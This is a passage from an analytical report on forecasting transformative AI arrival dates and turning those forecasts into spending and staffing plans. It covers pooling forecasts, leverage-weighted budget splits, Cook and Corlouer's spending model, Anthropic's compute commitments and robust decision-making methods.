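The AI Futures forecasts need a different correction, because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose the foundation starts with a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, the middle of the group's range. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and that a slowdown would rule out arrival by then, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50% = 35%. The foundation has to estimate the 30% itself, and should take particular care if it funds campaigns for a slowdown, because their success would change the arrival date.

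### Judging the sources

Long-range forecasts can't be scored yet, so people usually judge forecasters by how they did on questions that have already been settled. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to eighteen.

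| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | Happened in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (LEAP medians) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
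| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof |

The Olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's own account of its 2022 tournament, and the task-length figures come from the spring LEAP survey. Three days before that survey closed, METR published the result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

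These errors all point the same way, but two mistakes could explain almost all of them, so they are not five separate reasons to distrust the forecasters. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise, missing that a jump from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

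Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. For a foundation that cares about changes in society, their accuracy here matters at least as much as their accuracy on benchmarks. It would be a mistake to make a slow forecast of transformation many years earlier just because the same people underestimated progress in mathematics.

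In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in its own April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event set two years after publication would take between 27 and 34 months. That is a good result for a detailed scenario that many people thought absurdly fast. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

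The group's probabilities have been less steady. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up from AI that the group now infers from METR's report. The group admitted this and listed possible reasons without settling on one. Such openness is a reason to read its forecasts, but a planner should expect another large revision, in either direction.

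Skill at short-run forecasting may not carry over to long-run dates. A forecaster can often predict next year's benchmark results by extending a measured trend a few steps. To predict transformative AI, she must also know whether the trend will continue and what level it has to reach, and she could get either wrong even if she had been right about every benchmark until then. Ord points out that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, which was Kokotajlo's estimate in April. If the required length is 100 times longer than she thinks, reaching it will take another 6.6 doublings, or just over two years. If growth has by then slowed to one doubling a year, because companies can't keep increasing their computing power so quickly, those doublings will take more than six years.

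AI systems' results on elections and sports are weak evidence of how well they can predict when transformative AI will arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, so an organisation can get good answers to those cheaply. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions.

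### Combining the forecasts

Suppose that the foundation has two sources left after all this. Source A resembles the AI Futures Project and gives a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years. Source B resembles the LEAP experts and gives 10%. The foundation puts a weight of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B, meaning that it thinks there is a 30% chance that A's account of AI progress is the right one. The pooled probability is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. Repeating this for later dates gives a whole distribution:

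| Within | Source A | Source B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 years | 80% | 20% | 38% |
| 20 years | 90% | 45% | 58.5% |

With a break-even probability of one third, the foundation should spread its spending over fifteen years. The board doesn't need to agree on a weight of exactly 0.3 for A. If the weight is w, the pooled probability is 60w + 10(1 − w) per cent, which reaches one third when w is about 0.47. Board members who would put 20% and 40% on A should therefore choose the same plan.

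Averaging the probabilities at each date is safer than averaging the dates themselves. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median answer for AI that could do 90% of paid tasks was 25 years, but the mean was 65, because a few very distant dates can greatly raise a mean. Someone who thinks the event will never happen has no date to average, but can give a probability of 0% for every date.

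Forecast users can update the weights using the sources' track records. Suppose an event occurs that A had given a 30% chance and B a 10% chance. Multiplying each source's weight by the probability it gave the event yields 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for A and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for B. Dividing each by their total, 0.16, gives new weights of about 0.56 and 0.44. The pooled chance of arrival within five years rises to 38%, which is enough to change the foundation's plan. The calculation makes sense only if the event tests what the sources disagree about. A surprising revenue figure might show that A understands customers better without showing that AI will soon speed up its own development.

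Averaging forecasts loses a lot of information when they rest on rival models. Lifland and colleagues think that AI is already speeding up AI research and that the speed-up will grow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than in the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend.

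The evidence can't yet settle this, because METR's report is about Anthropic and Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Both sides could be right about the companies they looked at. The choice of weights is therefore a judgement, and someone could reasonably use 0.2 or 0.5 instead of 0.3.

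The foundation's 25% is an average of two models' forecasts, 60% from A and 10% from B. The foundation should spend quickly if A is right, but not if B is. Two models that each gave 25% would produce the same average, but then finding out which was right would not affect the decision. The foundation should therefore report both forecasts alongside the average. The two futures may also call for different work, because AI would change quickly inside a few companies under A, while governments would have years to watch it spread through the economy under B.

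A panel's median forecast shows neither how much the experts disagree nor how uncertain each of them is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

### Common errors

The pooled median in the table above is about 16 years away. A foundation that planned for arrival on that date would ignore the one-in-four chance of early arrival. It would also be preparing for a date that is not especially likely under either source's forecast, since Source A gives only 10% to the whole period between ten and twenty years from now, and Source B gives 25%.

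Wide disagreement also makes it easy to pick the source one likes. Ord expects many government ministers to do this when an expert tells them that the date is uncertain. They will assume a late date because the evidence can't rule one out. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. People who like urgent work can make the opposite mistake. One protection is to set the weights before seeing what they imply for the budget. Another is to ask what weight the preferred plan would require. For example, a board member who wants the three-year plan has to believe that source A is at least 47% likely to be right, and can be asked why.

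The hardest error to notice is counting forecasters as independent when they share evidence or copy one another. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks changes in the forecasts of well-known forecasters. They mostly moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and later ones in 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. Much of this could be a sensible response to the same news, but some of it is deference, which forecasters occasionally acknowledge. In August, Kokotajlo's own reading of the data suggested that the extra speed AI gives to coding doubles about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher.

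Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. In August, the AI Futures Project found that its three ways of dating an Automated Coder gave similar answers, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, METR reported results that were unexpected under the model with any of its authors' parameter settings. All three methods fed into the same model, so they could share its mistakes.

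Shared evidence can have a large effect on a pooled forecast. If five forecasters say 50% and a sixth says 10%, weighting them equally gives 43%. If the five all changed their minds because of the same report, the foundation might do better to treat them as a single source, which lowers the figure to 30%. The two figures are on opposite sides of the foundation's break-even probability. Before pooling the forecasts, the foundation should ask each forecaster what they thought before hearing the others and which piece of evidence moved them most.

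## Turning a distribution of dates into a plan for money and staff

The foundation's 25% forecast is below its break-even probability of one third, so if it has to choose a single plan, it should spread its spending over fifteen years. But most budgets can be divided, so the foundation could put some money into work that helps only if AI arrives early and the rest into work for later dates. Its staff could divide their time in different proportions from the money. To work out the shares, the foundation needs to know how likely each arrival date is and how much its effort would achieve if AI arrived then.

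### Weighting dates by leverage

The simplest way to combine the probability of each case with how much work would achieve in it is to multiply them. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 25%, and the foundation thinks a day's work would achieve three times as much in that case as it would if AI arrived later. The weight on early arrival is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and on later arrival it is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The two cases then matter equally to the foundation's plans, although later arrival is three times as likely.

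*Timelines to what?* proposes applying such weights to the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than to the date when AI reaches some level of ability. Some of these decisions will come before AI becomes transformative and others after, so a plan can still be useful after that date. The paper calls the weighted result the DIAL distribution, short for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage".

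Its example is someone considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make their work after graduating 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the median date in the example, seven years of work without the degree are worth as much as five years with it (5 × 1.4 = 7). With a full distribution of arrival dates, getting the degree is slightly better.

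The next step is to replace arrival dates with decision dates. The shares in the first row below come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. They are later than his forecast for AI itself, which gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
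| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| DIAL share | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

The last row is the product of the first two, rescaled to add up to 100%. If we use only the first row, the student should take the degree, because working throughout scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and studying until 2029 scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the last row, working throughout is better, scoring 87 against 60 for the degree, because a student who takes the degree misses the years that count most.

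According to the proposal, the multipliers of 3 and ⅓ may be totally wrong. They are adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey. But the student only needs to judge whether early work has a real advantage, not whether that advantage is twofold or fivefold. The degree was ahead by so little that any leverage above 1.2 for the years before 2029 reverses the choice. At a leverage of 3, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to be worth taking.

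Someone might give the years before 2029 a large share of the important decisions partly because so few people are working on AI safety now. If she then triples that share for the same reason, she is double counting.

### Splitting a budget

A student has to take the degree or not, but a foundation can do some of each. Suppose it has 12 units of money and spends x of them on work for early arrival and 12 − x on work for later arrival. In each case the result grows with the square root of the money, so the foundation has to spend four times as much to achieve twice as much. With a 25% chance of early arrival, the expected result is:

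V = 0.25√x + 0.75√(12 − x)

At the best split, the last bit of money must be worth the same on either side, or the foundation could gain by moving some across. This is the first-order condition, which sets the derivative of V to zero:

0.25 / (2√x) = 0.75 / (2√(12 − x))

Rearranging gives √(12 − x) = 3√x. Squaring gives 12 − x = 9x, so x = 1.2. Early arrival has a quarter of the probability but gets only a tenth of the money, because with square-root returns the money divides in proportion to the squares of the weights, here 1 to 9.

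If work for early arrival has twice the leverage, 0.25 becomes 0.5 in both equations. Then √(12 − x) = 1.5√x, so 12 − x = 2.25x and x = 12 / 3.25, or about 3.7.

| Leverage of work for early arrival | Best early spending, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| ½ | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 6.0 |

The best split is very sensitive to leverage, but misjudging leverage only slightly reduces what a foundation achieves. A foundation that spends 1.2 units on early arrival when it should have spent 3.7 achieves only about 3.5% less than it could have. Similarly, raising the probability of early arrival from 25% to 35% more than doubles the best early spending, from 1.2 to 2.7 units, but the foundation would gain only 1.5% by adjusting its spending to match.

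If returns do not diminish, the foundation shouldn't split the money. The expected result becomes 0.25x + 0.75(12 − x) = 9 − 0.5x, so every unit spent on early arrival lowers it. Doubling the leverage changes this to 9 − 0.25x, and the best early spending is still zero. Once leverage exceeds 3, the best early spending jumps to all 12 units. Uncertainty about the date therefore justifies a mixed budget only if each kind of work becomes less productive as the foundation spends more on it.

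A donor who provides a thousandth of a field's money should usually give their whole donation to whichever kind of work the field is neglecting, even if they think the field should do both, because a gift that small doesn't affect the returns to either.

### Cook's model of when to spend

The split budget doesn't account for the interest that saved money can earn or the years that research takes to accumulate. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models both. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save.

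The user enters two points on a timeline forecast, and the program fits a curve through them. Savings grow by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with diminishing returns. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The two stocks determine how prepared the world is, and an S-shaped curve converts preparedness into the probability that AGI goes well. At medium difficulty, that probability is 10% if AGI arrives immediately.

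The funder wants to maximise what the model calls utility:

U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the probability that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, which allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. Utility is the overall chance of success, with later successes discounted so that one in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

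If the median AGI date is 2030 and difficulty is medium, the funder's best schedule is to spend about 30% of its capital each year until 2030. With a median of 2040, the figure is about 12%. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) then asked how much a funder would lose by following a schedule built for the wrong timeline. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one from Metaculus (median 2039).

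| Correct timeline | Utility with the short schedule | Utility with the medium schedule | Gain from using the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.213 | 0.178 | 20% |
| Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

The funder loses more by wrongly expecting AGI soon, because money it has already spent can't grow. The figures in Cook's summary don't match the worked cases: a 40% gain for correcting from medium to short timelines and 20% for correcting from short to medium. He probably swapped the two directions and rounded 35% up, since he writes elsewhere in the post that people confident in short timelines have more to gain from better forecasts. In a second version of the model, where the funder uses up skills, people and trust as well as money, the gains are 18% for correcting to short timelines and 45% for correcting to medium. An organisation that exhausts its staff too early may therefore lose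 even more than one that runs out of money.

Cook finds little or no gain from changing the schedule when a funder's credence in the short timeline moves by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it moves from 40% to 60%. The split budget behaved the same way for a similar reason: plans close to the best one do almost as well.

Both timelines date from 2022. The short one had a 25% chance of AGI by 2025, and the medium one had the same chance by 2030. Anyone using the model now has to enter new dates and new estimates of the money available. Cook and Corlouer started from a total of $32.3 billion held by effective altruist donors, of which they assumed $4 billion was for AI risk. More than half of the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published. In their test, halving the money for AI risk reduced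 utility by 31%, more than following the wrong schedule does in either of Cook's cases.

Many of the other inputs are guesses too. The model has about 40 parameters, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more. His 90% confidence interval for how fast influence fades implies a half-life of between three months and four and a half years. The returns to research spending are just as uncertain. He assumes that doubling spending produces 1.23 times as much new research, whereas square-root returns would produce 1.41 times as much. With his figure, the foundation would spend 2.1 of its 12 units on early arrival instead of 1.2.

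Cook later ran the model many times with randomly chosen values for nearly all the parameters. The best constant rate of spending was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates were much lower than those from his best guesses, partly because he compared only simple schedules. He also warns that he used few samples. The rates were still higher than the 3% a year or less that he and Corlouer estimated funders were spending. The advice to spend faster than funders did in 2022 therefore still held when the parameters were randomly chosen, but the rate of 30% a year depended on his best guesses.

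The model may also be wrong in ways that random inputs can't reveal. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is that it has no good way to represent safety research that others fund. It also assumes that the funder's work never delays AGI. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount rate was much too high. The same reader wondered whether the model was discredited by its result that the funder's effort peaks after the single most likely year for AGI. A late peak is less strange than it sounds because timeline forecasts have long tails, so AGI will probably not have arrived by its most likely year, and the funder's resources are growing quickly in the meantime.

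### Orders for computing power

AI companies face a similar choice with far more money at stake, and one of the two mistakes can put them out of business. They have to reserve data centres a year or two before they use them, without knowing what their revenue will be by then. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained how he thinks about this in February 2026 in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview that Fortune (2026) also reported on.

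Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he ordered $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue would be only $100 billion by then if the growth came a year late, or $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

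Amodei thinks there is an even chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. When Patel asked why he was not then ordering far more computing power, Amodei answered that he was less sure how soon customers would pay for the AI. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow within a year or two, but that it could take five. Even a perfect forecast of the technology would therefore leave him unsure how much to order.

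An example shows why the threat of bankruptcy matters so much. Suppose a unit of computing costs $1 billion and brings in $3 billion if customers use it. (Amodei used the same ratio in a made-up example of the industry, in which the company also pays for training.) There is a 70% chance that growth comes on time and customers want 100 units, and a 30% chance that it comes a year late and they want only 10. The company has $40 billion in reserve.

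| Units ordered | Profit if growth is on time | Profit if growth is late | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 70 | $140 billion | −$40 billion | $86 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | −$70 billion | $119 billion |

An order of 100 units has the highest expected profit, but if growth is late, the company loses $70 billion, which it can't cover, and goes bankrupt. If its owners value the business at $500 billion, the expected result of that order is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 500, a loss of $10 billion. The best of the three orders is then 70 units, the most the company can order and still survive late growth. Ordering 100 would be better only if the company were more than 88% sure that growth will be on time.

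In November, before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, Amodei called computing power the company's "deepest business dilemma". Ghaffary and Forgash (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*, report that he listed strong profit margins and cash in hand as ways to reduce the risk of the bet, and said that paying for computing was a main reason for selling shares. Similarly, in the example, another $30 billion in reserve would make the order of 100 units survivable. Amodei was also trying to persuade investors to buy, so his description of his own caution needs checking against what Anthropic has ordered.

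The growth that he declined to rely on has happened so far. Annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, about eight times the figure ten months earlier. Ordering too little computing power caused problems. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that the company was running out in late 2025 and then signed dozens of contracts to get more. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found in the share prospectus that the company was buying $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in one quarter.

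Anthropic has since ordered much more. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) put its commitments at $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which it must pay however much compute it uses. By November the total was nearly $901 billion, with some payments running to 2045. About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. If revenue stayed at October's rate, Anthropic could pay that but would have little left for anything else. Its customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). The near-term payments are roughly what Amodei's rule would allow, but the later ones depend on revenue continuing to rise.

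Contracts that a buyer can cancel reduce the cost of ordering too much. Anthropic can largely cancel its SpaceX deal, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. But Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX can cancel too, possibly before replacement computing is ready. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) adds that suppliers may deliver late, which would lose Anthropic sales even if it had predicted demand correctly.

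### Whether to bet on early arrival

An AI company that plans for early growth is ruined if the growth comes late. Someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has the opposite fear, that transformative AI will arrive before the work is done. In his Forethought essay, Ord therefore recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He worries that some people already working on AI risk go further and bet on early arrival, neglecting work that would be useful if AI took longer.

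Neglectedness is the most common reason for planning around early arrival. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its risks, so each person's work matters more. Ord accepts this, and thinks it sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people can plan better for the near future, because it is easier to predict how AGI will be developed and how power will be balanced between countries. Ord suggests that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, double-digit unemployment and very different public attitudes to regulation. Work tailored to today's companies and politicians could be useless by then.

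Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives later. If early arrival has a 25% chance, it accounts for two thirds of the total risk (0.25 × 30% = 7.5%, against 0.75 × 5% = 3.75%). This is a reason to focus on early arrival, unless it almost guarantees a catastrophe. In that case, work may do more good in futures where AI arrives later and there is a chance of succeeding. Cook and Corlouer's model allows for this, but when AGI is likely to come soon, saving money for later is only occasionally the best choice in the model. In one such case, the chance of success was 0.1% if AGI arrived at once.

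Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. Delaney thinks switching from short-term work to long-term work is easier than the reverse, because if AI turns out to be far off there will be time to make a new plan. This is more convincing for staff than for money. After three years of testing current models, a researcher can start something slower, and will probably have learned something useful. A foundation that has spent its whole endowment has nothing left to redirect, which is why Cook's funder lost more by wrongly expecting AGI soon. Some slow work also can't be put off, such as Delaney's example of building a community, which takes years however much money is available at the end.

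Forethought's note on leverage, by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, gives the most detailed case against assuming that early scenarios deserve extra weight. If AI arrives later, people working on its risks will have had time to gain money, colleagues and understanding. Taylor and MacAskill also argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They estimate that, without a takeover, the future would be about 30–50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the earlier one.

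These percentages shouldn't carry much weight. Taylor's estimates imply an advantage of 29% for 2035 and MacAskill's imply 54%, but they disagree widely about the value of a future without takeover. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible, she puts it at about 0.2 to 0.3 and he puts it at about 0.04 to 0.07. They admit that 2027 might have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their distinction between money and staff is more useful. Experienced people who can start now may well be able to reduce risk enough in the early case to make up the difference. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year or two.

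The foundation could therefore use different leverage figures for its grants and its staff. If early arrival halves the leverage of its grants and doubles that of its staff, the square-root formula gives early arrival 3% of the money and 31% of the working time. Delaney similarly thinks that people already at AI companies or in important government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and school pupils on later dates, even if they all believe the same forecast. For the field as a whole, he suggests acting as if AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of the forecast, though he calls this very simplistic. In the foundation's pooled forecast, the 30th percentile is about seven years away and the median is sixteen.

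Working harder is another way to bet on early arrival. Ord says that people preparing for AI don't know whether they are in "a sprint or a marathon". Suppose an employee can work 25% harder, at the risk of burning out and leaving after five years. If AI arrives in five years, the extra effort adds the equivalent of 1.25 years of normal work. If it arrives in fifteen, the employee gains 3.75 years if they keep up the pace and loses 8.75 if they burn out. With a 25% chance of early arrival, the extra effort is worthwhile only if the chance of burning out is below one third. If work has triple leverage when AI arrives early, and normal leverage otherwise, that limit rises only to 40%. Neither Delaney's list nor the DIAL proposal includes burnout, so a manager deciding whether staff should work harder has to estimate that chance separately.

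## Planning with scenarios and trigger points when the probabilities are not trusted

The foundation's 25% chance of early arrival depends on the weights it gave its two sources, and other reasonable weights could have given 20% or 35%. A planner who distrusts such a figure can look for a plan that works acceptably in many futures, and decide in advance which events should make her change it.

### When not to rely on one distribution

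Choosing the plan with the highest expected value works well if the people deciding roughly agree on the probabilities, can check the forecasters' records and can survive a bad result. Planning for transformative AI may meet none of these conditions. Board members may disagree so deeply about how AI progresses that the average of their probabilities describes nobody's view. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. Some old predictions of human-level AI have failed, but nobody can yet score the current forecasts of transformative AI, so the board has little experience to help it decide how much weight to give each forecast. A bad result can also be ruinous, as it would be for an AI company that ordered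 far too much computing power.

Probabilities can still be useful. A planner who uses them can allow for ruin by entering a large enough loss in the payoff table. Working from scenarios also involves some judgment of probability, because whoever picks the scenarios has decided which futures are likely enough to include. But a planner who distrusts the probabilities can bring them in later, once she knows which of them affect her choice. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. The danger is greatest when a planner settles on one forecast and does not consider what would happen if it were wrong.

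### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making is a method of finding plans that hold up in many futures. It grew out of work in the early 1990s at RAND, an American research institute. Lempert and Popper recall that they were then working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. Planners have since used the method mainly for water, energy and coastal flooding. Seven American states, for example, used it to look for ways to make the Colorado River's water supply less vulnerable.

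As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, explain, the analysts do not use their models to describe a best estimate of the future. They work in four steps:

1. They list the plans, the goals and the uncertain factors.
2. They run a computer model to see how each plan would do under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors.
3. They look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
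4. They change the plan to fix its weak points, and test it again.

The table below illustrates the idea with four futures. The first and third columns repeat the foundation's earlier scores for early and late arrival. In the second, governments take over AI development, so advice to companies loses most of its value. In the fourth, AI arrives late and a market crash has destroyed much of the endowment. The foundation also has a new option, a staged plan that spends a third of the money within three years and holds the rest until the board has more evidence.

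The figures in brackets are regrets. The regret of plan a in future x is the best score that any plan achieves in that future, minus the score of plan a:

R(a, x) = max U(b, x) − U(a, x), where the maximum is over every available plan b

| | Early, companies lead | Early, governments take over | Late, endowment grows | Late, endowment collapses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year plan | 10 (0) | 4 (1) | 5 (3) | 5 (0) | 3 |
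| Fifteen-year plan | 4 (6) | 3 (2) | 8 (0) | 3 (2) | 6 |
| Staged plan | 8 (2) | 5 (0) | 7 (1) | 4 (1) | 2 |

The fifteen-year plan fails badly if companies build transformative AI early, and the three-year plan does worst if AI arrives late and the endowment grows. The staged plan is the best choice in only one future, but its regret is never more than 2.

Suppose the board accepts a 25% chance of early arrival, but can't agree on how to divide that between companies and governments, or on how likely a crash is. The staged plan has the highest expected value as long as the probabilities of the first and last futures add up to between 12.5% and about 58%. Board members with very different views of politics and markets can probably agree that the total falls in that range.

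Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest can go wrong, because the rule ignores how likely each future is. Without the staged plan, the rule would favour the three-year plan, whose largest regret is 3, over the fifteen-year plan, whose largest regret is 6, even if the board thought early arrival had only a 1% chance. An irrelevant option can also change the ranking. Suppose a new plan scores 12 if AI arrives late and the endowment grows, and zero otherwise. Adding it raises the three-year plan's largest regret from 3 to 7 and leaves the fifteen-year plan's at 6. This reverses their order, even though the rule would not select the new plan, which has a larger regret than either. Planners can use regret to find weak points without using it to make the decision.

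The online essay *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* proposes applying these methods to AI governance by generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. Water planners can check their physical models of rivers against decades of measurements, but nobody has a comparable model of how a policy would affect AI development. Although a program could fill in the foundation's table for thousands of futures, the scores would still depend on the same few guesses about what each plan achieves.

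### Gruetzemacher's framework

Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher on technological forecasting, kept the probabilities but attached them to a map of many technologies. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), he argues that a forecast consisting only of dates is undesirable, and he also wants to know which technologies lead to which.

A forecasting team begins by collecting trends in AI progress, data on publications and patents, surveys, and expert interviews. It can add forecasts from prediction markets, superforecasters or a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's.

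The next step is the central one, which Gruetzemacher calls judgmental distillation mapping. Through several rounds of questionnaires and interviews, the team reduces this material to a map of 6 to 30 technologies or scenarios, with arrows showing which ones help bring about others. For example, the team might show an expert a trend line, ask her whether the trend can continue, and present other experts' objections to her.

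The team then asks the experts for dates, but only for technologies close enough to forecast with ordinary methods. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates the rest. It draws a date for each nearby technology from the experts' distribution, follows the arrows to get dates for the later ones, and repeats this many times to obtain a distribution for each.

Suppose automated AI research requires agents that work reliably for weeks and a cheap way to check their output, and arrives a year after both exist. Experts give the agents a 70% chance of existing by the end of 2029 and the checking method a 50% chance. If the two are independent, automated research has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 (0.7 × 0.5). If both depend on the same investment boom, they will tend to arrive together, and the chance could be as high as 50%. The team therefore has to ask about such links as well as the dates.

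Strategic planners start from the finished map and add the politics, economics and social reactions it leaves out. They might write three or four broad scenarios for officials, draw up a more detailed network of scenarios for their own use, or play through the future in a game. The forecasters use the map to choose better questions for the next round, which might be a year later.

The earlier paper *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI) by Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) covers other ways to draw such maps. One is scenario network mapping, which uses workshops that last several days and have about 20 participants. Participants can break any scenario down into smaller ones or treat it as part of a larger one. A typical network has 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional scenario planning.

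A fuzzy cognitive map gives each concept a value between 0 and 1, and each arrow between concepts a weight. If public concern about AI has a value of 0.8 and the arrow from concern to regulation has a weight of 0.5, concern raises regulation by 0.4. The 0.4 is the strength of an influence, not a probability, so the foundation could not compare it with a break-even probability.

| Method | Scenarios on the map | Gives probabilities | Main weakness, according to Gruetzemacher |
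|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario network mapping | 30–50 | No | Slow, and needs 15–20 experts |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | 8–18 | No, but gives other numbers | Limited value for both numbers and judgement |
| Judgmental distillation mapping | 6–30 | Yes | Expensive, and needs experts of many kinds |

Gruetzemacher compared a method he had invented with its rivals before anyone had tested it, so the table shows what he designed it to do, not how well it works. The case for mapping in general was also thin. Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought the best evidence for it was the failure of a different method. In 2009, 13 researchers met to draw a single roadmap to human-level AI, but they mostly recommended routes that matched their own research and never produced one. A new method could easily have the same problem, especially if it leaves a lot to the team running it.

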